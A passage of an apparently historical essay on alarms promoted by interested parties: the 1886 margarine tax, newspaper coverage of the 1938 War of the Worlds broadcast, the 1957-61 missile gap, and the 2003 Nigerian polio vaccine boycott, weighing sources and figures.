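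Supporters of the bill had a good reason to concentrate on colour. A guest in a hotel or boarding house never saw the label on the tub, but white margarine was hard to mistake for butter. The House committee also pointed out that the dye added nothing to the taste or food value, and that people who wanted a cheap spread could buy white margarine for less than before. William Cowherd of Missouri thought the tax would still be a hardship. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine* recounts that he told the House a working man taxed in this way must "eat that bread unbuttered". Manufacturers responded by selling white margarine with a separate dye for customers to mix in at home. Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink* reproduces a 1948 advertisement for the Delrich brand that shows a "color berry" for this purpose.

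The tax lost its support in Congress when margarine's ingredients changed. By the 1940s makers were using more vegetable oil, and Midwestern congressmen whose districts had once produced milk now represented soybean growers as well. The Depression and wartime rationing had also made margarine more popular. President Harry Truman signed the repeal in March 1950.

### What the evidence supported

The complaint about fraud was largely true. Appalachian History (2019) quotes a witness who told Congress that an Ohio manufacturer had supplied its lowest grade to a dealer for 11 cents a pound, including one cent for protection, and that the dealer had sold it to miners as butter for 25 cents. The House committee of 1900 likewise reported that manufacturers promised to protect retailers from prosecution. Both accounts come from the dairy side, but opponents of the tax conceded much of the point.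 Hammond had no doubt that he had unknowingly eaten butterine for years at his Washington hotel. The Charleston Merchants' Exchange opposed the tax in an 1886 telegram, printed in the Congressional Record, but asked states and cities to stop shops from selling margarine as butter.

It is harder to establish how many people were deceived. The committee said that dealers sold four-fifths of coloured margarine illegally, but that figure covers sales that broke a state's law, which might forbid yellow margarine even when the customer knew what it was.

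The warnings of ruin rested on poor figures. Hopkins put the country's margarine output at 200 million pounds or more a year, while one of New York's dairy officials put it at 50 million or more. Hopkins said the country made 1,600 million pounds of butter, so the ratio of margarine to butter was either one to eight or one to thirty-two, depending on the estimate. W. D. Hoard, the president of a north-western dairymen's association, declared that a single Chicago factory made three times as much butterine in a week as Wisconsin made butter. He had calculated that Wisconsin's 38 million pounds a year came to 73,000 pounds a week, but the correct figure is about 730,000, so by his own figures the factory made less than a third as much as Wisconsin.

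Butter prices had fallen, and margarine probably contributed. But New York's merchants also handled 13 million more pounds of butter in 1885 than in 1882, and a larger supply tends to lower the price. Farmers who faced no competition from an imitation were suffering too. Scott complained in the same speech that wheat growers were getting only about 50 cents a bushel.

Experts of the time disagreed about margarine's effects on health, but the better-supported opinion was that properly made margarine was safe. Students who argued against the tax in an 1888 Harvard debate cited chemists who found margarine as healthful as butter. The Harvard Crimson's *English IV* lists professors from Columbia, Cornell, Yale and the Stevens Institute among their authorities. Illinois's board of agriculture reached a similar conclusion about clean, correctly labelled margarine, according to a butter merchant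 in McAlpine's pamphlet who regretted it. A Professor Clark, who ran experiments for New York's dairy commissioner, called margarine indigestible and dangerous. Two of his four reasons, that it might carry germs and that makers might be tempted to use harmful ingredients, were objections to careless manufacture.

Some of that concern was reasonable. Prominent makers admitted to a New York senate committee that they used nitric acid in processing. The highest temperature they admitted to was 120 degrees Fahrenheit, which would not make fat from a diseased animal safe. But dairies did not usually heat their milk either, and raw milk made people ill too. In 1899 the Treasury published a list of the ingredients makers were using. Lard and beef oil accounted for 61 per cent, and milk, cream and butter for 21 per cent. Most of the rest was salt and cottonseed oil. The list contains neither nitric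 acid nor sugar of lead, but it dates from thirteen years after the scare and might not include a chemical that makers washed out.

### The trans-fat sequel

Margarine did turn out to be harmful, but for a reason that nobody gave in 1886. In the early twentieth century, chemists learned to harden liquid vegetable oil by treating it with hydrogen. When manufacturers stop the process partway, some of the oil becomes trans fat, whose molecules have an altered shape. In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan fed volunteers a diet high in trans fat and found that it raised the harmful form of cholesterol in their blood and lowered the protective form. In a study published in 1993, which had followed about 85,000 American nurses for eight years, those who ate the most trans fat had about 50 per cent more heart disease than those who ate the least. In 2015 American regulators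 decided that these partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe in food.

The discovery a century later that trans fat contributes to heart disease does not vindicate Howard or Hopkins. The margarine they attacked consisted mostly of beef fat and lard, and the process for hardening oils with hydrogen did not yet exist. Beef fat contains a little natural trans fat, but so does butter. The campaigners warned of germs, acid, rotten teeth and insanity. They had no evidence about heart disease and would have made the same speeches if margarine had stayed harmless. Congress repealed the tax just as makers were turning to the hardened vegetable oils that later proved dangerous. It did so partly because soybean farmers grew the raw material.

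### Two accounts of the law

The National Milk Producers Federation, the dairy industry's lobby, still defends the Act of 1886. Its *Dairy Defined* (2020) describes the Act as an early victory for consumers, who then had no protection from adulterated and sometimes deadly food. In its account, honest farmers stopped meatpackers from selling dyed animal fat as butter, and the federal role that Congress accepted in 1886 prepared the way for the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906. The federation says the legal definition of butter is still the only such food standard that Congress itself has set. This is a fair defence of the definition and the labels, but it leaves out the federal tax. The federation also has a current interest in the story, since it wants regulators to stop makers of plant-based drinks from calling them milk.

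Economists and legal scholars have concentrated on the tax. Dupré (1999), in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter*, uses the interest-group theory of government to explain why the United States and Canada treated margarine so harshly. According to a summary by AIER, a free-market research institute, she found that margarine makers often mislabelled their product, but that dairy producers wanted more than proper labels, so they invented stories about the harm margarine could do and used them to press for taxes and bans. The legal scholar Geoffrey Miller covered the American case in a 1989 article whose title places it at "the dawn of the special interest state".

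Interest-group politics explains the tax better than consumer protection does. A law aimed only at fraud would not have needed to make up the difference in production costs, as Scott wanted, or to put a 2-cent tax on margarine sold under its own name. Political positions on both sides also followed the interests of the people who produced the ingredients. In 1900 Henry tried to win over Southern congressmen by telling them that margarine used only about 2 per cent of the country's cottonseed oil, so their farmers had little to lose from the bill. In the 1949 repeal debate, Cecil White of California told the House that "each side is fighting for its own interest" and that neither denied having a strong lobby.

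## Newspapers, radio and the War of the Worlds broadcast

On Sunday 30 October 1938, the CBS radio network broadcast a play about Martians invading New Jersey. The next morning, newspapers across the United States reported that it had caused a mass panic. Researchers have since concluded that very few people panicked. Newspapers were competing with radio for advertising and breaking news, and some historians argue that they exaggerated the panic to discredit a rival. Nobody has produced a document from a newspaper office that states this motive, as the dairymen had stated theirs in print, so the argument depends on what the papers published and what they stood to gain.

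### The play and the headlines

The Mercury Theatre, the company of the 23-year-old actor and director Orson Welles, adapted the play from H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*. The scriptwriter, Howard Koch, disguised the first part as an ordinary evening of radio. A news bulletin about explosions on Mars interrupted a programme of dance music, and further bulletins described a meteor near Princeton, creatures with death rays and a cloud of poison gas. CBS announced four times that the story was fiction, but surveys afterwards found that 40 to 50 per cent of listeners had tuned in late (Potter, 2003, *"Jitterbugs" and "Crack-pots"*). In the weeks before, real bulletins about Hitler and the Munich crisis had interrupted programmes in much the same way.

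The *New York Times* headlined its report "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact". The Old Radio Times' *75th War of the Worlds Anniversary issue* (2013) reprints it in full. According to the newspaper, more than twenty families in one Newark block ran outside with wet cloths over their faces, and a Newark hospital treated fifteen people for shock. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that newspapers own jointly, sent out a national round-up by Harner, *Hysteria Sweeps Nation When Radio Reports Mythical War*. Harner wrote that five students fainted at a North Carolina college and that a woman ran into an Indianapolis church screaming that New York had been destroyed.

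Editorial writers then criticized radio itself. The *New York Times* blamed radio officials for presenting fiction in the form of real news flashes, and told the industry that it had "adult responsibilities". *Editor and Publisher*, the newspaper trade's journal, questioned whether radio was competent to report news at all. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made no new rule and punished nobody, but its chairman, Frank McNinch, got the networks to agree informally not to use fictional news flashes again.

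### What newspapers had to lose

National advertisers' spending in newspapers fell from $260 million in 1929 to $163 million in 1934, while their spending on network radio rose from $18.7 million to $42.7 million, according to *The War Against Radio*, an article in the trade magazine Radio Today. Publishers had reason to resent this, but the Depression did them much more harm. Even if the networks' entire gain had come from newspapers, it would explain only $24 million of the newspapers' $97 million loss. Figures in Broadcasting (1950), another trade magazine, support the same conclusion. Network radio's share of national advertising more than doubled between 1930 and 1932, from 5.3 to 11.3 per cent, while the newspapers' share held steady at about 45 or 46 per cent. Both sets of figures end at least four years before the War of the Worlds broadcast.

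The other dispute was over news. In April 1933 the AP's members voted to stop supplying the networks, and the American Newspaper Publishers' Association resolved that papers should print radio schedules only as paid advertisements. When papers dropped the schedules, readers usually complained until the papers restored them. CBS set up its own news service that autumn.

The publishers then threatened the networks directly. According to The Nation's *Radio Invades Journalism* (1935), they said they would stop printing radio schedules and might call for a congressional investigation into how the government allocated wavelengths. Broadcasters had to renew their licences every six months, and the networks gave in. From March 1934 they aired only two five-minute news bulletins a day, without sponsors and hours after the same stories had appeared in print.

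The pact lasted little more than a year. Independent stations ignored it and bought news from new agencies. More than a hundred publishers owned radio stations, and 27 of them bought news from the largest new agency while still voting to keep the pact. By the spring of 1935, two of the three big press agencies were selling news to broadcasters. By then, Marlen Pew of *Editor and Publisher* was comparing radio to "corner gossip". When the journal used the War of the Worlds broadcast as an example in 1938, its complaint about radio was at least three years old.

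### How many people panicked

The audience survey closest to the event was by the ratings firm C. E. Hooper, which telephoned 5,000 households that night and asked what they were listening to. Only 2 per cent named a play, Welles's programme or something else that indicated CBS, and none said they were listening to a news broadcast, according to Slate (2013). A popular comedy show with the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen aired at the same time, and several CBS stations, including Boston's, did not carry the play.

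Hooper's figures are good evidence that the audience was small but weaker evidence that nobody was fooled, because 2 per cent of 5,000 households is only about a hundred. If one in fifty listening households had mistaken the play for news, Hooper would still have had a 13 per cent chance of finding none. The firm also missed homes without telephones and could not reach anyone who had run into the street.

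Hadley Cantril, a Princeton psychologist, gave much larger estimates in *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). According to Time's *Anatomy of a Panic*, he estimated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them took it for news and 1.2 million were frightened or disturbed. He relied heavily on a poll that the American Institute of Public Opinion took six weeks after the broadcast. He preferred it because it covered small towns and homes without telephones, but he admitted that its audience figure was more than twice as large as any other and that the publicity might have affected the answers. By then people had read about the programme for weeks, and some may have wrongly remembered hearing it.

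If the audience was under 3 million, as the other measures implied, then by Cantril's own proportions fewer than 600,000 people were frightened. Being frightened did not necessarily mean panicking, since listeners often expected a radio thriller to frighten them. Cantril's team also interviewed 135 people in depth. It chose 100 of them because the play had upset them, so the interviews could help explain why people were afraid but not how many were.

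Cantril had a stake in the panic too. In *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, Pooley and Socolow (2013) use archival records to show that his radio research project was over budget and short of publications when its grant was coming up for renewal. When he applied for another $3,000, he called the panic an "almost unparalleled source of data". CBS had the opposite interest. Its researcher Frank Stanton wrote a questionnaire on the night of the broadcast, partly because he suspected people would accuse the network of stirring up the population. He later recalled that most people had not heard the play and that those who had took it as a prank. CBS never published the survey, although Cantril used its data.

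For *Broadcast Hysteria* (2015), A. Brad Schwartz read 1,974 surviving letters to Welles, his producer, CBS and the FCC. According to "Fake News and False Memories", a review in *Reason* by the media historian Michael Socolow, six of the letter writers said they had fled their homes and at least thirteen more had been ready to. Most of the letter writers were more worried about how gullible other Americans were.

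The letters were written soon after the broadcast, so they are less prone to faulty memory than a later poll, but their writers were not a random sample. Someone who had fled in fear of Martians might not want to tell the government. Opinion also varied by recipient. Potter reports that 91 per cent of the letters to Welles's company were favourable, but only about 40 per cent of those to the FCC. By her figures, people sent more than 3,800 letters to CBS, the company and the FCC, so Schwartz had about half of them.

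*When Historians Traffic in Fake News* (Pooley and Socolow, 2018) suggests that fewer than 50 Americans panicked enough to flee outside. That is probably too low, since the *New York Times* alone reported that 42 people had rushed into two Harlem police stations saying they were packed and ready to leave. It also reported that the police had sent an ambulance, three radio cars and an eight-man emergency squad to families in Newark.

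But the newspaper reports are too unreliable to give a total either. Cantril's researchers checked a rumour that the Newark hospital had treated people for shock, and found it false. Six New York hospitals told them they had no record of anyone brought in because of the broadcast. No newspaper confirmed a suicide. Socolow adds in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that *Life* magazine staged its famous photograph of a farmer waiting for the Martians with a gun.

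Much of the disagreement arises because Cantril counted people who felt afraid, while Schwartz counted people who said they had fled. It is plausible that several hundred thousand listeners felt some alarm and that thousands telephoned somebody to check. Far fewer left home, perhaps a few hundred at most, though nobody can count them reliably.

### The case that newspapers did it on purpose

Jefferson Pooley and Socolow argue in their Slate article that newspapers inflated the panic to convince advertisers and regulators that radio was irresponsible. The earlier threats and the editorials make this believable. They cite Ben Gross, the radio editor of the New York *Daily News*, who remembered driving through deserted Manhattan streets as the play ended. A few hours later, his paper put the panic on its front page. W. Joseph Campbell, who studies media myths, writes in the BBC's *The Halloween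 myth of the War of the Worlds panic* (2011) that the broadcast gave newspapers an exceptional chance to condemn a competitor.

None of this shows that an editor knowingly printed a falsehood. Gross's recollection, published in 1954, does not establish what he told his colleagues that night.

Skeptic Ink's *Terror from the skies* (2013) objects that the fight between press and radio was almost over by 1938, and that editors would have run such a good story anyway. Accounts of Schwartz's view differ. Michigan Public (2015) reads him as blaming newspapers eager to discredit radio, while The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015) describes him as doubting that motive because newspaper circulation had grown along with radio. However, a publisher could gain readers and still resent losing advertisers.

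The timing of the coverage doesn't look much like a campaign. At 8.48 p.m., while the play was still on the air, the AP told editors that a studio dramatisation had prompted the calls they were getting. Campbell found that most newspapers dropped the story from their front pages within a day or two, though publishers who wanted to turn regulators against radio had good reason to keep it there.

Newspapers that did not compete with CBS for advertisers, and so had nothing to gain from hurting it, also exaggerated the panic. A New Zealand paper of 2 November 1938, held by the National Library of New Zealand, described hysteria spreading across America "like a flame" and hundreds of motorists dashing inland through traffic signals.

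### How the story could grow without a plan

The play aired late on a Sunday, when few reporters were working and morning papers were close to deadline. Campbell (2010) argues that editors therefore had little choice but to rely on the news agencies, which compiled round-ups of incidents from many places without examining any of them closely.

The incidents came from a skewed sample. The *New York Times* took 875 calls that evening. People who were enjoying the play, or listening to Edgar Bergen, had no reason to ring a newspaper, so the journalists heard mostly from the worried. Even then, many of those callers were sensibly checking an alarming report they had heard.

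The AP then combined what newspapers in different cities had heard from callers and sent the result back to newspapers. The *New York Times* and the *Arizona Daily Star* printed the same sentence, copied from one AP report, about "weeping and hysterical women" telephoning the *Providence Journal*. A reader who saw both papers might have thought that two sets of reporters had found the same thing. The *Star* added that excited listeners had called its own office for half an hour. Journalists in each newsroom could honestly believe in a national panic, because their own telephones were ringing and the AP was reporting the same from other cities.

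Haste and the appeal of a good story explain the news reports at least as well as a plot does. They do not explain why editorial writers moved so quickly from a frightening play to whether radio was fit to report news. Commercial rivalry explains that better. It may also have made editors less inclined to question the story, though editors in New Zealand were no more sceptical. An interest can shape coverage this way without anyone deciding to deceive, because people seldom investigate a report that suits them.

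The story later suited broadcasters as well. CBS dramatised the panic in 1957 as "The Night America Trembled" and featured the broadcast in its 75th-anniversary celebrations in 2003. Pooley and Socolow point out that a network has to persuade advertisers that it has great power over its audience, and a story about a nation fleeing from a radio play serves that purpose well. If any publisher hoped the scare would drive advertisers away from radio, it did not deter the Campbell Soup Company. Welles's programme had no sponsor when the play aired, but Campbell soon took it on and renamed it *The Campbell Playhouse*.

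## The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, Americans heard that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. They had no way to check, because the Soviet government hid its missile bases and the American government kept its evidence about them secret. Present claims about an AI race with China are also hard to check. The expected Soviet lead, known as the *missile gap*, never existed. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the United States never had fewer long-range missiles in place than the Soviet Union during those years.

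### From bombers to missiles

The missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet long-range bomber. Air Force intelligence assumed that about twice as many existed, and by 1956 the official forecast was 500 within four or five years. Economists at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) studied photographs of the tail numbers and found planes numbered 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none numbered 25 to 29. This gap suggested that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed, and so had built only about half as many. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints this account from a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, together with a declassified CIA history of the missile estimates.

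The two agencies were still arguing in August 1957, when the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. No defence against it existed. In October the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A month later the National Intelligence Estimate, the joint forecast of the American intelligence agencies, predicted that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. According to Kaplan, no solid evidence supported the Soviet figure. Air Force intelligence had in effect reused its figure for Soviet bombers.

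President Dwight Eisenhower had meanwhile asked a committee under Rowan Gaither to study early warning of an attack and the protection of civilians. In a secret report finished that November, the committee warned that a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground. The contents soon reached the newspapers, and one announced that survival required enormous spending on arms.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, deliberately encouraged these fears. He said in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs, and he boasted that its factories turned out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. His boasts persuaded the public, and in June 1959 CIA analysts also accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

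### Four agencies and three forecasts

By 1960 the intelligence agencies could no longer agree on a forecast, so the estimate issued that August gave three. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* reproduces the estimate's conclusions, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the figures for mid-1961. The actual numbers come from the CIA history in Bird and Bird. All figures are for ICBMs on launchers.

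| | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force forecast | 200 | 700 |
| CIA forecast | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy forecast | 50 | 200 |
| Actually deployed | 4 | 91 |

The order of the forecasts matches what each service stood to gain. A forecast of a large Soviet missile force gave the Air Force a reason to buy more bombers and missiles. The Army and Navy competed with it for funds, and the Navy was building submarines to carry its own missile, Polaris. If the Soviets had few ICBMs before 1963, Polaris would be at sea before American bombers were in much danger, and the case for a huge Air Force programme would weaken. All the agencies drew on much the same evidence, so their budget interests very likely influenced their forecasts.

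But interest can't explain the whole error. The Army and Navy had an interest in a lower estimate, yet their forecast for mid-1961 was still more than twelve times too high. The CIA bought no missiles or bombers, although it had earlier estimates to defend, and its forecast was nearly forty times too high.

All four were wrong partly because they knew the Soviets were testing a working ICBM and assumed they would deploy it widely. The missile flew well, but it was enormous, needed elaborate launching facilities, and could not hold its fuel for long. Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model, but American analysts did not know this. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) adds that analysts tended to assume the Soviets would build what Americans would have built in their place. The analysts also had reason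 to fear being surprised again. David (2020) points out that American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik.

The wording of the forecasts also inflated the expected gap. Until January 1960, officials usually told Congress how many missiles the Soviets *could* build, and politicians compared that figure with the number the United States planned to build. When Defence Secretary Thomas Gates switched to forecasting how many the Soviets *would* probably build, the expected gap vanished. Senate Democrats suspected that the administration had changed the measure to hide the danger.

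### How to read an empty map

The August 1960 estimate stated that nobody had enough direct evidence to say how fast the Soviets were deploying ICBMs. Earlier that year, an interagency group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many from a list that the Air Force had been reluctant to share, and could confirm only the test range.

The Army's intelligence chief argued that this failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates. He was right, whatever the Army hoped to gain. Roland Inlow, who headed the CIA's Guided Missiles Branch, had worked out from American experience that a force of 500 ICBMs would require hundreds of thousands of construction workers and many factories, and hiding them all would have been difficult. The Air Force replied that the U-2, an American spy plane, had not yet photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, and that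 the Soviets were bound to seek military superiority.

The first part of that reply was reasonable. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear strike force, went much further and gave briefings that purported to show Soviet missiles hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. If analysts treat a failure to find missiles as evidence that they are well hidden, no search can prove the analysts wrong.

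The Air Force accepted proposals to spread its bombers over more bases and keep some in the air at all times, which required more aircraft and wore them out sooner. But it resisted putting the bombers in underground shelters. Officers said that shelters might cost $10 billion and still not keep out radiation, but Kaplan believes their real objection was that shelters would take money from bombers and missiles.

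Air Force analysts may still have believed their own estimates. Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961 and rejected their figures, later insisted in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that they had acted in good faith and misread limited data. Kaplan says they were under constant pressure to make their estimates fit the Air Force's budget, but an officer who already believed that the Soviets wanted to destroy America would not have felt much need to resist that pressure.

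### The senator, the contractor and the candidate

In the summer of 1958 Thomas Lanphier told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, that the CIA was failing to detect many Soviet missile tests. Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, America's first ICBM, and a large Soviet programme would help it win orders. Symington was preparing to run for president. He took Lanphier to see Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, who asked an interagency committee to investigate. Its chairman, an Air Force colonel, reported that nothing supported the claim. The Soviets had tested six ICBMs, and Lanphier's informants may have been counting shorter-range missiles too.

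Lanphier then pointed out that, in Convair's experience, a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready for use, so six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1959 or 1960. He concluded that the CIA had miscounted the tests, but over the following months Dulles's staff reluctantly decided that the forecast was wrong.

Journalists described the gap as if it already existed. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an article from the time, reported that Khrushchev believed his missiles could already destroy much of the West's bomber force. The Air Force also wanted more money. According to Time's *The Coming Missile Gap*, keeping bombers constantly in the air would cost $1 billion a year, and the Air Force wanted $464 million to begin work on a new supersonic bomber, the B-70. Eisenhower's administration cut that request to $70 million.

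Some people spread the alarm without knowing how selective their information was. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the joint estimates after 1958 and relied on the Air Force's own. Its analysts thought they were being cautious when they tested their conclusions against an attack by only 150 or 250 missiles, because they did not know that other agencies were predicting 50. In January 1959 the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter published an influential article arguing that the United States might be unable to strike back after a surprise attack. He said that counting missiles on each side was beside the point, but his argument depended on the Soviets having enough missiles to destroy the American bases.

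John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Reeves says Kennedy was lying, because CIA briefers had told him there was no gap. The surviving evidence is less clear. Dulles did brief Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. But when Kennedy asked how the United States compared, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department, according to a letter described in Day's *Of myths and missiles*. Nine days later, the CIA's own forecast gave the Soviets 150 ICBMs by mid-1961, more than twice as many as the United States had planned in 1957 to have by then. Kennedy could therefore have believed that the Soviets would soon lead in ICBMs. He had less excuse for treating this as a lead in nuclear strength. McNamara recalled that in 1961 the United States had about 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300.

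### What Eisenhower could not say

Eisenhower doubted the gap from the start. When the charge began to spread in 1958, he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had happened to the bomber gap. Goodpaster reported that the old forecasts had relied on false assumptions about production, including a second Bison factory that the Soviets never built. Eisenhower also had photographs from the U-2 and data from a radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet missile tests.

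When Symington came to see him that August, Eisenhower could not mention either source. The U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace, and nobody in Congress knew about them. Eisenhower could say only that Symington's informants did not know everything senior officials knew. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* reported that in public he praised American missile progress and complained of a "hangdog attitude of humiliation". This sounded complacent to his critics, and he had an interest in saying it because he was defending his own record as president.

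Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the missile gap but no proof. The U-2 had not photographed most of the places where the Soviets might have put ICBMs, and he halted the flights for sixteen months because he feared the diplomatic consequences. He resumed them under pressure to settle the argument. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in the north, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In his last *Annual Message to the Congress on the State of the Union*, Eisenhower (1961) called the bomber gap a fiction and said that the missile gap looked like another.

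### The view from orbit

McNamara reached the same conclusion within about a month of taking office. In February 1961 he told reporters, thinking he was off the record, that there was a gap but that it favoured the United States. The story was in the papers that afternoon, and Republicans, perhaps jokingly, asked for the election to be rerun. McNamara could not yet prove this, and in May the CIA still thought the Soviets would have 50 to 100 ICBMs on launchers by mid-year.

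The proof came from CORONA, a secret satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in 1958. After more than a dozen failures, one satellite returned usable film in August 1960, and that single mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Analysts knew to look along railway lines, because such large missiles had to travel by rail. They also learned that launch sites resembled the installations at the test ranges. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the missile gap was a hoax. By that summer, satellite photographs had shown that many suspected sites were empty or in the early stages of construction.

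In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then they had good coverage of more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible launch complexes, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The new complexes held about eight launchers each, so the 200 launchers the Air Force had predicted would have filled 25 of them. If each complex had an even chance of being in the area covered, the analysts should have found about twelve, and the odds of finding five or fewer were roughly 1 in 500.

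The Air Force dissented again, but its estimate had fallen to about 50 launchers. That was still far too high, though the photographs could not rule it out, since 50 launchers would have filled only six or seven complexes. The Air Force now forecast 250 launchers for mid-1963, while the other agencies forecast 75 to 125, a range that included the true figure of 91. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to publicise the gap, leaked the new figures.

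### The cost and the remaining danger

Nobody can say exactly what the scare cost, because the United States would have built missiles without it. After Sputnik, the government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By September 1967, it had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos, 656 missile launchers on 41 Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers, according to *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967). Eisenhower had begun both missile programmes. McNamara defended planning for the "worst plausible case" even when he knew there had been no gap. The scare also increased funding for science and student aid, and added to the pressure for the satellites that showed the gap did not exist.

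The American lead created a danger. Some officers in Strategic Air Command wanted a plan to destroy Soviet nuclear forces before the Soviets could use them. McNamara denied that the United States ever had the means to do this safely. But he said the Soviets believed the United States was trying to acquire the means, and that this belief obstructed arms control for decades.

The Soviet threat was real, however. The September 1961 estimate that refuted the missile gap also counted 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Western Europe, and warned that even the small ICBM force gravely threatened several American cities. Those figures supported a policy of deterring an attack, but not the claim that the Soviets could soon destroy America's ability to retaliate.

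The United States expected a missile gap for about three years. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that it then spent much longer underestimating how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. He had a reputation to defend, since his 1959 article had added to the alarm, but anyone can test his claim by comparing the forecasts with the later counts. If he was right, the forecasts were too low in years when the armed services still had good reason to want them high.

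## Vaccine fears in Nigeria and the Philippines

A false alarm about a vaccine leads people to give up protection against a disease that is spreading, unlike the missile gap, which led Americans to arm against a threat much smaller than they feared. In 2003, religious and political leaders in northern Nigeria told parents to refuse polio vaccine, and the virus spread from Nigeria to about twenty countries that had been free of it. These leaders made their accusations openly and may have believed them. In 2020, the US military began using fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against a Chinese COVID-19 vaccine. An officer who took part later told reporters that they had not been thinking about public health.

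### What the leaders said was in the vaccine

Polio is a viral disease that can paralyse children for life. In 1988 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN children's fund UNICEF and other partners began a campaign to eradicate it. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) puts the number of cases worldwide at more than 350,000 in 1988 and just under 500 in 2001. Nigeria was one of the last countries where the virus still circulated. Vaccinators there went door to door, putting drops of weakened live virus into children's mouths.

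In July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician in the northern city of Kano, called for polio vaccinations to stop. He headed the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, which advised the northern states that had adopted Islamic law. Ahmed claimed to have evidence that the vaccine contained substances that cause infertility. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* (Jegede, 2007) quotes him as blaming "modern-day Hitlers" for adding these drugs along with viruses known to cause AIDS. Other leaders claimed the vaccine contained agents that cause cancer, and suspected a Western plot to reduce the world's Muslim population.

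Five states suspended the polio vaccinations. Bauchi, Niger and Zamfara missed only one round, according to *Polio Vaccines* (Yahya 2006), but Kano, with almost 8 million people, stopped vaccinating for about a year. Its governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, argued in February 2004 that it was a lesser evil to sacrifice two, five or even ten children to polio than to let hundreds of thousands or possibly millions of girls become infertile.

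Shekarau's argument can succeed with very little evidence. If a million girls are at risk, and infertility is as bad as paralysis, then accepting ten cases of polio makes sense even if the chance that the vaccine causes infertility is only 1 in 100,000. Ten was far too low, since Kano had 184 confirmed cases in 2004 alone, according to *Progress Toward Poliomyelitis Eradication*, a 2005 report by the CDC, the American public health agency. But even if the boycott had caused all 184, a chance of about 1 in 5,400 would be enough for the argument to hold. The same reasoning could justify refusing almost any medicine, so the dispute depended on whether anyone had real evidence against this vaccine.

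### What the leaders stood to gain

In April 2003 President Olusegun Obasanjo, a Christian from the south, won re-election against Muhammadu Buhari, a Muslim from the north, whose party challenged the result in court. Shekarau belonged to Buhari's party and had just won the governorship of Kano from Obasanjo's party. Nigerian states control basic health care, so a governor could halt a federal vaccination campaign. Kaufmann and Feldbaum (2009), in *Diplomacy And The Polio Immunization Boycott In Northern Nigeria*, judge that Shekarau had a political interest in making things difficult for Obasanjo. A WHO official told Ghinai and colleagues that the vaccinations became a "pawn" in a strategy to get more money from the federal government. The polio programme also offered many well-paid jobs, and southerners controlled the appointments.

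Shekarau had another reason to listen to Ahmed, whose council had supported him in the election. The council was also in a dispute with Obasanjo's government, which had declared Islamic law in the northern states unconstitutional in 2002. Ahmed had said that Muslims would go to war over it. The vaccine dispute gave Ahmed a national audience. In early 2004, the UN secretary-general sent an envoy to Nigeria, who spent four hours arguing with him.

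### Why people believed the warning

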